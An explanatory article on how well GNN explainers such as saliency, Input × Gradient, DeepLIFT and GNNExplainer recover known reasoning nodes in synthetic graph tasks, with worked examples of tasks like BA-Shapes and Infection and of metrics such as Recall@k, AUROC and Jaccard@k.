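# Do saliency, Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT and GNNExplainer find the nodes that matter in a graph task?

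## Graph neural networks, explainers and what it means for a node to matter

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a vector for each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Chemists train GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and banks train them to look for fraud in networks of payments. The output is a label or a number, with no explanation of how the model computed it. An explainer takes a trained model and one input, and scores the parts of that input by their importance to the prediction.

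On real data it is hard to tell whether an explainer's scores are right, since nobody knows in advance which nodes a given network relied on, such as which atoms of a molecule. Synthetic tasks partly solve this problem because the researcher writes the rule that sets the correct answer, and so knows which nodes determine it. These are called reasoning nodes or ground-truth nodes, and a good explainer should presumably give them its highest scores. Researchers can check saliency, Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT and GNNExplainer in this way. How to interpret the results depends on how one defines "importance".

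### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges, which join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges; in a citation network, the nodes are papers. Each node v has a list of numbers x_v, its features, which might record the chemical element of an atom or the words in a paper. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) distinguish two tasks in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node, such as the topic of a paper. In graph classification, it predicts a label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule inhibits the growth of bacteria.

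A GNN is a stack of layers, and each layer carries out one round of message passing, in which every node collects and combines its neighbours' vectors. Write h_v^(k) for the vector of node v after layer k, starting from the features, so that h_v^(0) = x_v, and write N(v) for the set of v's neighbours. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, layer k computes

a_v^(k) = AGGREGATE^(k)( { h_u^(k−1) : u ∈ N(v) } )

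h_v^(k) = COMBINE^(k)( h_v^(k−1), a_v^(k) )

AGGREGATE reduces the neighbours' vectors to a single vector, and COMBINE merges that with the node's own vector from the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights in these functions. All nodes share the same weights, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) describes at least eight earlier models using a scheme of this kind. In the paper's version, the message from one node to another can also depend on the receiving node's vector and on features of the edge, such as the type of a chemical bond.

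After one layer, a node's vector reflects its direct neighbours, after two layers its neighbours' neighbours, and after K layers every node within K steps. In node classification, the model predicts a node's label from its final vector, so the features of nodes more than K steps away cannot affect the prediction. An explainer that reports those features as important is wrong. In graph classification, a readout function first merges all the nodes' final vectors into one, often by adding them.

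The nodes of a graph come in no particular order, so AGGREGATE and the readout must give the same result however the nodes are numbered. Sums, means and maxima all meet this condition, but Bahi (2026) notes in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that a sum can preserve the full collection of neighbours' values, whereas a mean discards the number of neighbours and a maximum discards all but the largest value. If one node has two neighbours whose single feature is 1, and another has four such neighbours, the sums are 2 and 4, but the mean and the maximum are 1 for both nodes. A model that relies on either the mean or the maximum therefore cannot tell the two nodes apart by their neighbours.

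Three common architectures differ mainly in this step. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed the graph convolutional network (GCN), which adds up the vectors of a node and its neighbours after dividing each by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. A node's degree here is its number of edges, plus one for the node itself. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues multiplies the node's own vector by 1 + ε, where ε is a fixed or learned number, adds the neighbours' unscaled vectors, and feeds the total through a small neural network. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, introduced the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

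Bahi considers the attention weights in a GAT an unreliable explanation, although they show how much each neighbour counted in each layer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a similar history in language processing, where researchers treated attention weights as inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that claims of inherent interpretability need the same testing as any separate explainer.

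### Explainers and attribution scores

Saliency, Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT and GNNExplainer are all post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing its weights, and instance-level, meaning that they explain one prediction at a time. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, contrast instance-level explanation with model-level explanation, which looks for graph patterns that lead a model to predict a given class, whatever the input.

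An instance-level explainer returns attribution scores, one number for each node, edge or feature. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) defines an edge explainer as a function from the graph's edges to the real numbers. A node explainer is the same, but for nodes. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) calls the scores a soft mask when they lie between 0 and 1, and a hard mask when every score is exactly 0 or 1. A threshold turns a soft mask into a hard one.

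Yuan and colleagues sort instance-level explainers into four families by how they compute scores. Gradient methods use rates of change, perturbation methods alter the input and observe the output, decomposition methods divide the output among the inputs, and surrogate methods fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the network's behaviour near one input. None of the four explainers covered here is a surrogate method.

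Saliency and Input × Gradient are gradient methods. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly, and software computes it with the same backward pass used in training. Saliency scores a feature by the size of its gradient, while Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Yuan and colleagues object that plain gradients show how sensitive the output is to an input rather than how important the input was.

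DeepLIFT runs the model twice, once on the actual input and once on a neutral reference input, such as all zeros, and divides the difference in output among the input features. He, Rafiey and colleagues class it as a decomposition method. GNNExplainer is a perturbation method. It assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each edge, and often to features as well, then adjusts the weights step by step so that the weighted graph yields the original prediction with as little of the input as possible. The final weights are the scores.

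Methods from different families can give identical scores. Suppose the model is linear and its output is the sum over all nodes of w_v·x_v, where w_v is a fixed weight. Setting x_v to zero lowers the output by w_v·x_v. Input × Gradient also gives w_v·x_v, because the gradient is w_v, and so does DeepLIFT with a reference of zeros. Only saliency differs, because it ignores x_v and gives the size of w_v. He, Rafiey and colleagues, drawing on earlier proofs, note the same agreement between Input × Gradient and removal for one-layer linear networks. Removal, Input × Gradient and DeepLIFT can give different scores when the network contains nonlinear steps, most commonly the ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

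### A six-node example

One ReLU is enough to make the choice of explainer consequential. Take a graph of six nodes, numbered 1 to 6, each with a single feature x_v, a mark that is either 1 or 0. Nodes 1 and 2 have the mark 1, and the other four have the mark 0. The task is graph classification: does the graph hold any marked node? Model A adds up the marks and passes the sum through a ReLU:

s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + x_6

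y = 1 − ReLU(1 − s)

An output of 1 means yes and 0 means no. Here s = 2, so y = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. If no node had a mark, s would be 0 and y would be 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. With one to six marks, the output is 1, so Model A is right on every possible input.

Model A is a GNN without message passing. Each node's vector is its mark, the readout sums these vectors, and a single ReLU turns the sum into the output. The edges between the six nodes therefore have no effect on the output.

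Either marked node alone would have given the same output, since with one mark s = 1 and y = 1 − ReLU(0) = 1. Nodes 1 and 2 are therefore redundant evidence, meaning that each is enough for the prediction without the other. The same is true of two copies of the same toxic group in a molecule.

### What "this node matters" can mean

A node can matter because the task's rule depends on it. In the example, any marked node satisfies the rule, so a researcher writing down the reasoning nodes would naturally list nodes 1 and 2. The list is a fact about the task, and the researcher can complete it before training any model. But it still involves a choice, because either node is enough by itself. A researcher who wanted the smallest sufficient evidence would list only one of them, with no reason to prefer it to the other.

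A node can also matter because the model used it, and a model may reach the right answers without following the rule. One standard synthetic task plants five-node "houses" in a larger graph, each a square with a triangle for a roof, and treats the whole house as the explanation for a node's label. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle alone leads to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. A network that had learned to detect triangles would score well on this task without using the bottom two nodes of the house. Model A, by contrast, follows its rule exactly. The marks of nodes 1 and 2 each contribute half of s, and the other four nodes contribute zero.

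Finally, a node can matter because changing it would change the output. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) describes finding these counterfactual explanations as a search for the smallest change to the graph that flips the prediction, typically by removing edges or modifying node features. In the six-node graph, clearing the mark on either node 1 or node 2 alone lowers s to 1, and marking any one of the other four nodes raises it to 3, but y stays at 1 in every case. By this test, no node matters when nodes are changed one at a time. The smallest change that flips the answer is to clear both marks.

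The difference is just as large when the answer is no. In a graph with six unmarked nodes, marking any one of them changes the output from 0 to 1, so every node matters to the output. A list of reasoning nodes for the same graph could reasonably be empty, because none is marked, or contain all six, because one has to check them all to know that.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers use different words for matching the model and matching the rule. Faithfulness is how well an explanation agrees with what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg use plausibility to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. In work on graphs, Longa and colleagues measure plausibility more narrowly, as agreement with a known ground truth, which in a synthetic task means the reasoning nodes.

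An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, which produces reasons for a model's decisions. Its output will read well, but nothing ties it to how the model decides. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes an explanation of this sort for the model's actual reasoning. In such a setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

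Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human-provided gold labels to test faithfulness. Such labels reflect what the model ought to do, and an explainer should work equally well on wrong predictions. A list of reasoning nodes is a gold label of this kind. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, take the same position for graphs and leave planted ground truth out of their benchmark. Longa and colleagues keep it because an accurate GNN can be expected to have learned the concept behind the labels, and they run explainers only on inputs that the GNN classified correctly. If the model does use that concept, a high score against the reasoning nodes is also evidence of faithfulness. If it doesn't, a faithful explainer will score lower because it identifies the nodes the model actually used. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark of GNN explainers, notes that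 it is not always clear whether a model used the ground truth to make its decision.

Researchers usually cannot score explainers against the model's own reasons. *Zorro* (2021) likens collecting those reasons to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about" and calls it impossible. Model A is an exception only because its whole computation fits on two lines. For networks of realistic size, researchers instead use fidelity, a family of measures of how the prediction changes when they remove the highlighted parts or keep only those parts. Longa and colleagues use both versions. An explanation scores well on sufficiency if the highlighted parts alone preserve the prediction, and on comprehensiveness if removing them greatly changes it.

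On Model A, nodes 1 and 2 together do better on these measures than node 1 alone. Highlighting only node 1 passes sufficiency, because y stays at 1, but fails comprehensiveness, because node 2 keeps y at 1 after node 1 is removed. Highlighting nodes 1 and 2 passes both tests, and so does highlighting all six nodes. The full input is always faithful but useless as an explanation, so *BAGEL* also counts the size of an explanation.

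Attribution scores also assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg find that this assumption underlies much of the literature, though they do not endorse it. It fails in Model A, where the mark on node 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if node 2 has no mark but adds nothing if node 2 has one, so no single number for node 1 can represent both effects.

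## Synthetic graph tasks in which the relevant nodes are known

For a synthetic task, a program builds each graph at random, plants a pattern in it or marks some of its nodes, and computes the correct label with a rule. It also stores a list of the reasoning nodes with each label. The GNN trains only on the graphs and labels.

The rule that determines the label can be almost anything a program can compute. In the most common tasks, the label depends on a small planted shape, while in others it depends on a path, a count or a combination of chemical groups.

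### Planted motifs

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), who introduced GNNExplainer in the paper of that name, built four node-classification tasks by attaching motifs, which are small fixed subgraphs, to a larger base graph. In the best-known task, BA-Shapes, the base is a Barabási-Albert (BA) graph of 300 nodes. Such a graph is grown one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to connect to nodes that already have many edges. Ying and colleagues attached 80 house-shaped motifs of five nodes each to random nodes of the base, then added one random edge for every ten nodes as noise.

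The resulting graph has 700 nodes with four labels: top of a house (80 nodes), middle of a house (160), bottom of a house (160) and not in a house (300). Each house has one top node, two middle nodes and two bottom nodes. The nodes have no informative features, so the network must predict the labels from the edges. For a node in a house, the reasoning nodes are the five nodes of that house.

BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs. It has eight labels because the network must predict both a node's role and which of the two graphs it belongs to. Its nodes do have features, which are random numbers that correlate with the graph the node belongs to.

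In Tree-Cycles, the base is a balanced binary tree with eight levels, and the motifs are 80 six-node cycles. Tree-Grid uses three-by-three grids instead. In both datasets, each node is labelled as either in a motif or not. A tree has no cycles, so nothing in the base resembles the motifs. A BA graph contains triangles and squares by chance, and these look like parts of the house motif.

The motif's shape determines the distance over which the network must gather information. Any two nodes of a house are at most two steps apart, but the farthest nodes of a six-node cycle are three steps apart, and opposite corners of a grid are four steps apart. When a three-layer GNN classifies a corner node of a grid, the opposite corner cannot affect the prediction, even though it is listed as a reasoning node.

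BA-2Motifs applies the same idea to graph classification. Each graph is a BA graph with either a house or a five-node cycle attached, and the label is the type of motif. The relevant nodes are the five nodes of the motif.

Longa and colleagues designed four more graph-level tasks. In Grid, half of 1,000 BA graphs contain a three-by-three grid. The base graphs in that half have nine fewer nodes on average, so that the network cannot tell the classes apart by size. In Grid-House, positive graphs contain both a grid and a house, and negative graphs contain only one of the two. The three classes in Stars are graphs with one star-shaped motif, graphs with two, and graphs with three or four. Of the four tasks, only House-Color has node features. Each of its graphs contains one to three houses, only one of which is a single colour, and the label depends on whether that house is blue or green.

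### Infection

Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, used a toy problem about the spread of a disease. The nodes are people, who are sick or healthy and may be immune. The directed edges are relationships, some of which are virtual. A sick person infects every non-immune person to whom they have a non-virtual edge. The network predicts everyone's state after one round of infection, so the source of any new infection is a direct neighbour.

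Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, made the chains longer. In their version, called Infection, a node's label is the length of the shortest directed path to it from an infected node, and all nodes beyond a maximum distance share one top class. The only feature is whether a node is infected.

A small instance shows how the list of reasoning nodes comes about. Take eight nodes, A to H, of which A and G are infected, with these edges:

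A → B, B → D, C → D, E → D, F → E, G → F, D → H

A and G have label 0, and B and F have label 1. D has label 2 because of the path A → B → D, and E has label 2 because of G → F → E. H has label 3. No path leads to C, so C is in the top class.

The reasoning nodes for D are A, B and D itself. G is also infected, but it is three steps from D, so D would keep the label 2 if G were healthy. If A were healthy, D's label would rise to 3. C and E are closer to D than A is, but neither is on the shortest path from A to D. B is healthy, like C and E, and is a reasoning node only because it is on that path.

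Strictly speaking, the list is incomplete because it records only the path that is present. D has label 2 only because no infected node is closer. If C were infected, the label would be 1. The label therefore also depends on B, C, D and E all being healthy.

Adding the edge A → C creates another shortest path, A → C → D. Either path is enough to determine the label, so removing B no longer changes it. He, Rafiey and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by explaining only nodes with a unique infection path. Longa and colleagues instead compare an explanation with every valid path and keep the best match.

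Their graph has 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and each possible directed edge exists with probability 0.004, so a node has about four incoming edges on average. They reduced the classes to three: infected, one or two steps from an infected node, and farther away. Longa and colleagues say the original's top class begins at four steps, while He, Rafiey and colleagues say five. Five fits better with the four-layer networks that Faber and colleagues' code trains by default.

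Other implementations define the ground truth differently. The generator in the software library PyTorch Geometric (*Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.infection_dataset*) marks every edge within a chosen number of steps of any infected node. With a maximum of three steps, it would mark six of the seven edges in the example above, though only two of them are on the path to D. It produces one set of marked edges for the whole graph, so anyone explaining a single node would have to extract its path separately.

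Some versions make the spread random. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026), 2% of the nodes are infected at first and pass the infection to each neighbour with a fixed probability per step. The ground truth is the chain of infections that occurred in the simulation. A network that receives only the graph and the first carriers cannot determine which of several possible chains occurred. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) deals with this by repeating the simulation 1,000 times, on a population of 500 people with five initial infections, and counting every chain with a probability above 5% as ground truth. The labels are uncertain, so even a perfect model would be right only about 84% of the time.

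### Community and Saturation

In Faber and colleagues' second task, Community, the network has to assign a node to its community, a group of nodes with more edges among themselves than to the rest of the graph. Each neighbour contributes a little evidence, so no single path or motif determines the answer.

The third task, Saturation, tests negative evidence, meaning parts of the input that count against the prediction. He, Rafiey and colleagues describe a graph of 2,000 nodes, with 10 red nodes, 10 blue nodes and the rest gray. Each node's label is whether it has more red or more blue neighbours. Only direct neighbours count, so a one-layer linear network that sums their features reaches perfect accuracy.

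Suppose a node labelled red has three red neighbours, one blue neighbour and six gray ones. The red neighbours are evidence for the label, the blue neighbour is evidence against it, and the gray ones are irrelevant. A list of reasoning nodes would contain all four coloured neighbours without showing which are evidence for the label and which are evidence against it. Removing the blue neighbour or any one of the red ones would not change the label. The task is named after a related difficulty. When the red neighbours far outnumber the blue, the predicted probability of red is already close to 1, so a small change to any one neighbour hardly affects it.

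### Logical combinations of subgraphs

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, used real molecules with artificial labels. The features are atom and bond types. A molecule is positive if it contains every chemical group named in a rule. The four rules are benzene; fluoride and carbonyl; unbranched alkane and carbonyl; and amine, ether and benzene. The reasoning nodes are the atoms of the named groups.

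With such rules, a network might score well by checking for only one of the groups. If nearly all molecules with fluoride in the data also had carbonyl, checking for fluoride would be enough. The data therefore contain 1,200 molecules with both groups, 1,200 with only the first, 1,200 with only the second and 1,200 with neither. A network that checked only for fluoride would be wrong on one of these four sets, so its accuracy would be 75%. The networks that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues explained had accuracies above 95%.

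When a molecule contains the same group twice, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues accept the first copy, the second copy or both as a correct explanation, and use whichever fits the attribution scores best. They also include a regression task in which the ground truth is a number for each atom instead of a list of atoms. This task uses the Crippen model, which estimates a molecule's solubility by adding up fixed weights for its atom types.

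### ShapeGGen, a generator with adjustable settings

The tasks so far come with fixed settings, which makes it hard to tell why an explainer does well on one and badly on another. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a generator that lets the user change one setting at a time. It is part of GraphXAI, a software library for testing GNN explainers.

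ShapeGGen starts with many copies of a motif and grows a small subgraph around each, again giving preference to nodes with many edges. It then joins the subgraphs so that every node has between 1 and K motifs nearby, where a motif is nearby if at least one of its nodes is a direct neighbour. The label of node v is

f(v) = (number of motifs near v) − 1

In the standard dataset, SG-Base, K is 2, so the network has to distinguish nodes with one nearby motif from nodes with two. SG-Base has 1,200 houses, each in a subgraph of about 11 nodes, for a total of more than 10,000 nodes. Each node has 11 features, four of which correlate with the label. Neighbours tend to have similar features.

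The variants change this procedure. SG-Heterophilic gives neighbours dissimilar features, and SG-SmallEx uses triangles instead of houses. SG-MoreInform has 8 informative features out of 11, and SG-LessInform has 4 out of 21. In SG-Unfair, one feature stands for a protected attribute such as gender and correlates with the label.

The ground truth covers nodes, edges and features, but it marks more nodes as relevant than the labelling rule uses. The label of v depends only on motifs that include a direct neighbour of v, whereas the ground truth includes every motif node within L steps of v, where L is the number of layers in the network. In SG-Base, L is 3, so if the nearest node of a house motif is three steps from v, the ground truth includes that node even though the house does not affect v's label.

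### Molecules with rule-based labels

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) uses seven rules to label 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. The molecules have about 35 atoms on average. Three of the rules only require a certain kind of atom: boron, phosphorus, or any halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine). The indole rule requires a particular pair of fused rings. The PAINS rule covers a list of structures that tend to cause false positives in drug screening. The last two rules check whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

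For some molecules no atom should stand out. If a molecule contains no boron, the answer to the boron question is no, and no particular atom is the reason. Proszewska and colleagues call this a null explanation. How often it occurs varies greatly:

| Task | Molecules with the answer yes | Molecules with a null explanation | Share of atoms that count, where any do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 2.2% | 97.8% | 4% |
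| Phosphorus | 12.8% | 86.7% | 4% |
| Halogen | 56.5% | 44.1% | 6% |
| Indole | 36.9% | 63.3% | 31% |
| PAINS | 32.9% | 67.1% | 34% |
| More than four rings | 30.1% | 1.5% | 64% |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 5.5% | 1.4% | 50% |

In both ring tasks, most answers are no, but null explanations are rare because only molecules without rings have no relevant nodes. If the question is whether a molecule has more than four rings, the answer for a molecule with three is no, but the network still has to count those three rings.

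### Labels defined by absence

Reasoning nodes are hard to list when a label means that something is absent. In BA-Shapes, 300 of the 700 nodes are labelled "not in a house", so there is no house to list for them. Similarly, a molecule with fluoride but no carbonyl fails the rule because the carbonyl is missing, and a missing carbonyl has no nodes to list.

The network may not need the input to produce such an answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a network that outputs one class by default, through a bias term (a constant added regardless of the input), and switches to the other class only when it detects evidence for that class. On BA-2Motifs, such a network might detect only houses and output "cycle" whenever it detects none. The cycle's nodes would then be reasoning nodes under the rule, even though they play no special part in the prediction.

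Researchers have handled absence in at least three ways. He, Rafiey and colleagues, following Faber and colleagues, leave out the top class of Infection because it has no ground truth. Leaving out such a class is safe, but in some tasks it discards much of the data. In the boron task it would exclude nearly 98% of the molecules.

Longa and colleagues list every node that has to be checked. In their version of Infection, node H from the worked example belongs to the class "three or more steps away". To confirm this, a network must check that neither H nor any node with a path of one or two steps to H is infected, so the reasoning nodes are B, C, D, E and H. If the label were the exact distance, 3, they would be A, B, D and H. For the same node in the same graph, using the class "three or more steps away" instead of the exact distance therefore removes the infected node, A, from the list and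 adds two healthy ones, C and E.

Such lists also grow quickly. With four incoming edges per node, about 20 other nodes lie within two steps, compared with the two or three nodes on an infection path. For a graph-level question such as whether a molecule contains boron, the list would include every atom, so any ranking of the atoms would agree with it perfectly.

Proszewska and colleagues test null explanations for uniformity instead. An explanation gets a 1 if none of its attribution scores is an outlier, judged by the spread of the middle half of the scores, and a 0 otherwise. An explainer that gave every atom the same score would always get a 1, so they report this result separately from the one for molecules where some atoms matter.

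Requiring uniform scores is reasonable in the boron task, where any atom could have been boron and none was. It is harder to justify for indole, a benzene ring fused to a smaller ring containing nitrogen. A molecule with only the benzene ring is closer to being an indole than a molecule with no rings, so a faithful explainer might well highlight the ring as a partial match, which the test would count as an error.

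### What makes the reasoning nodes easy or hard to find

The tasks differ in several respects at once, which limits what we can learn by comparing any two of them. In the table, distance is the number of steps from the node being classified to the farthest reasoning node. It does not apply to graph classification.

| Task | The label depends on | Reasoning nodes | Distance | Informative features |
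|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | role in a house | 5 | up to 2 | none |
| Tree-Cycles | presence of a cycle | 6 | 3 | none |
| Tree-Grid | presence of a grid | 9 | up to 4 | none |
| BA-2Motifs | which of two motifs is present | 5 | – | none |
| Infection, exact distance d | shortest path | d + 1 | d | infected or healthy |
| Saturation | comparison of two counts | all coloured neighbours | 1 | colour |
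| Combinations of chemical groups | joint presence | atoms of all named groups | – | atom and bond types |
| SG-Base | count of nearby motifs | house nodes within 3 steps | up to 3 | 4 of 11 |
| B-XAIC | presence, count or size | 4% to 64% of atoms, or none | – | atom types |

An explainer that picked atoms at random would be right about 4% of the time in the boron task but 64% of the time in the ring-counting task, because a much smaller share of the atoms is relevant in the boron task. Scores from the two tasks are therefore not comparable unless the measure corrects for this difference.

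The farther away a relevant node is, the more irrelevant nodes a method could pick instead. In Longa and colleagues' Infection graph, a node has about 4 others one step upstream, 16 two steps upstream and 64 three steps upstream, ignoring overlaps. A three-step path includes only one node from each group. In Saturation, by contrast, every relevant node is a direct neighbour.

Informative features can make relevant nodes easier to find, even when there are few of them. Boron is rare, but its node feature distinguishes it from every other atom, so a model can recognise it without message passing. In BA-Shapes, nodes in the houses have the same features as nodes in the base, so an explainer can tell them apart only by their edges. Infection has both kinds of relevant node, because features identify the infected source but not the healthy nodes between it and the target.

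When a task depends on a count, the importance of each part depends on how many others there are. Suppose the task is to decide whether a molecule has more than four rings. If it has exactly five, destroying any one of them changes the answer from yes to no. If it has seven, destroying any one does not change the answer, even though the atoms of all seven rings are listed as relevant.

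## Recall@k: turning an explanation into a score

A list of reasoning nodes names a few nodes, whereas an explainer gives every node a number. Recall@k makes the two comparable by keeping only the k nodes with the highest attribution scores. Write R for the set of reasoning nodes and T_k for the k highest-scored nodes. Then

Recall@k = |T_k ∩ R| / |R|

where |R| is the number of nodes in R. If an explainer puts four of the five nodes of a house among its top five, its Recall@5 is 4/5 = 0.8. Before applying the formula, a researcher has to decide how to get one score per node and where to set k, and both choices can change which explainer comes out ahead.

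### From attribution scores to a ranking

Researchers, including Longa and colleagues, often score explanations only on test graphs that the model classifies correctly, because the model may have used the wrong nodes when its answer is wrong. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) does this and explains the model's predicted class. *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses every test graph. Its models predict a number, so there is no sharp line between right and wrong answers.

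If a study tests explanations only on graphs that the model classifies correctly, two models can be tested on different graphs. A model with 70% accuracy is probably tested on easier graphs than one with 95% accuracy. Using only the graphs that both models classify correctly avoids this.

Many explainers score every feature of every node, so the researcher has to combine several numbers into one. Suppose three nodes have four features each:

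| Node | Feature scores | Sum | Size of the sum | Sum of the sizes | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5, 0, 0, 0 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Node B ranks first under the plain sum, node C under the sum of the absolute values, and node A under the other two rules.

The plain sum puts a node that counts against the prediction at the bottom of the ranking, while the other rules can put it at the top. In the Saturation example with three red neighbours, one blue and six gray, all four coloured neighbours are reasoning nodes. If an explainer scores each red neighbour 1, the blue one −1 and the gray ones 0, Recall@4 is 0.75 with the signed scores and 1 with their absolute values. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) ranks nodes by the plain sum. Álvarez-Rodríguez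 and colleagues use the absolute value of the sum for integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one.

Edge scores need a different conversion. A node's score can be the sum, mean or maximum of its edges' scores. The sum favours nodes with many edges. A node with ten edges scored 0.1 gets a sum of 1, while a node with two edges scored 0.4 gets only 0.8, despite its higher mean and maximum. In a BA graph, the sum could therefore rank the most connected base nodes above the motif nodes. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues avoided the conversion by running GNNExplainer with one weight per node and none for the edges.

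Finally, the researcher ranks the nodes, computes Recall@k for each graph and averages the results. Suppose an explainer finds all 5 reasoning nodes in one graph and none of the 15 in another. The average recall is 0.5, although the explainer found only 5 of the 20 nodes. Pooling the reasoning nodes of both graphs would give 0.25.

### Chance level, precision and ceiling

In a random ranking of n nodes, each node has a probability of k/n of landing in the top k. The expected Recall@k is therefore also k/n, regardless of how many reasoning nodes there are. With k = 5, that is 0.2 in a graph of 25 nodes and 0.5 in a graph of 10, so a recall of 0.5 is well above chance in the larger graph but no better than chance in the smaller one.

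For node classification, n should include only the nodes close enough to affect the prediction. Gradient explainers give all the others a score of exactly zero, and counting them in n would make chance performance look worse than it is.

Making k a fixed share of the nodes keeps the chance level constant. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) removes the top 20% of a molecule's atoms, and choosing that share at random would give a recall of about 0.2 for a molecule of any size. The paper measures fidelity instead of recall, but it likewise reports how much better saliency does than a random choice of atoms.

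Precision is the share of the top k nodes that are reasoning nodes, |T_k ∩ R| / k. When k = |R|, precision and recall are equal because both divide the same overlap by the same number. When k is smaller than |R|, even a perfect ranking has a recall of k/|R|. A grid has nine reasoning nodes, so the maximum recall at k = 5 is 5/9, or about 0.56. Dividing recall by this maximum gives precision.

A single k can suit one task and not another. In the ring-counting task of Proszewska and colleagues, about 64% of the atoms are relevant, or 22 atoms in a molecule of 35, so recall@10 cannot exceed 0.45. In their boron task, only one or two atoms are relevant, so many mediocre rankings would reach a recall@10 of 1, just as a perfect ranking does. Setting k = |R| for each graph solves this, but it requires knowing how many nodes are relevant, which users of an explainer do not know on real data.

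### A worked example with other measures

In the earlier six-node graph, the reasoning nodes are 1 and 2. If an explainer gives nodes 1 to 6 the scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, node 1 ranks first, node 3 second and node 2 third.

| Measure | Value | Expected for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Recall@3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hit rate for the top node | 1 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.5 |
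| Attribution mass on reasoning nodes | 61% | 33% |

Recall@2 is 0.5 because node 3 took node 2's place in the top 2. With k = 3, that mistake no longer counts. Recall@k doesn't depend on the order of nodes within the top k or below it, so it suits a user who will look at only k nodes.

The hit rate is the share of graphs with at least one reasoning node in the top k. It measures whether an explainer finds a starting point, and it can be very lenient. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) reports it for the top five nodes in graphs of 8 to 12 nodes. In a 12-node graph with five reasoning nodes, a random top five would include at least one of them 97% of the time.

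AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen reasoning node scores higher than a randomly chosen other node. The example has 2 × 4 = 8 such pairs. Node 1 scores higher than all four other nodes and node 2 scores higher than three of them, so AUROC is 7/8. AUROC doesn't require choosing k, and it measures how well the scores order the nodes over the whole graph.

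An explainer can have a high AUROC even if its top-ranked nodes are all wrong. Suppose a graph has 100 nodes, five of them reasoning nodes, and an explainer ranks these five in places 6 to 10. Each reasoning node scores higher than 90 of the 95 non-reasoning nodes, so the AUROC is about 0.95, but Recall@5 is 0 because none of the top five is a reasoning node.

Groß and colleagues therefore treat AUROC as secondary to Jaccard@k, the number of nodes in both T_k and R divided by the number in either, with k = |R|. On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer scored higher than integrated gradients on Jaccard@k (0.57 vs. 0.54) but lower on AUROC (0.82 vs. 0.89). The Jaccard@k difference is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12 across five random seeds.

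Jaccard@k with k = |R| contains the same information as recall but gives partial matches a lower score. For one graph with recall r, it equals r/(2 − r), so finding four of five nodes gives 0.67 instead of 0.8. This formula is convex, so an average Jaccard of 0.57 implies an average recall between 0.57 and 0.73.

AUROC can also reveal an inverted ranking. In one task from Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, the model predicts how many houses a graph contains. Integrated gradients had an AUROC of 0.22 on this task, which means that in most pairs of one node inside a house and one outside, the outside node scored higher. Recall@k would show only that few reasoning nodes ranked in the top k.

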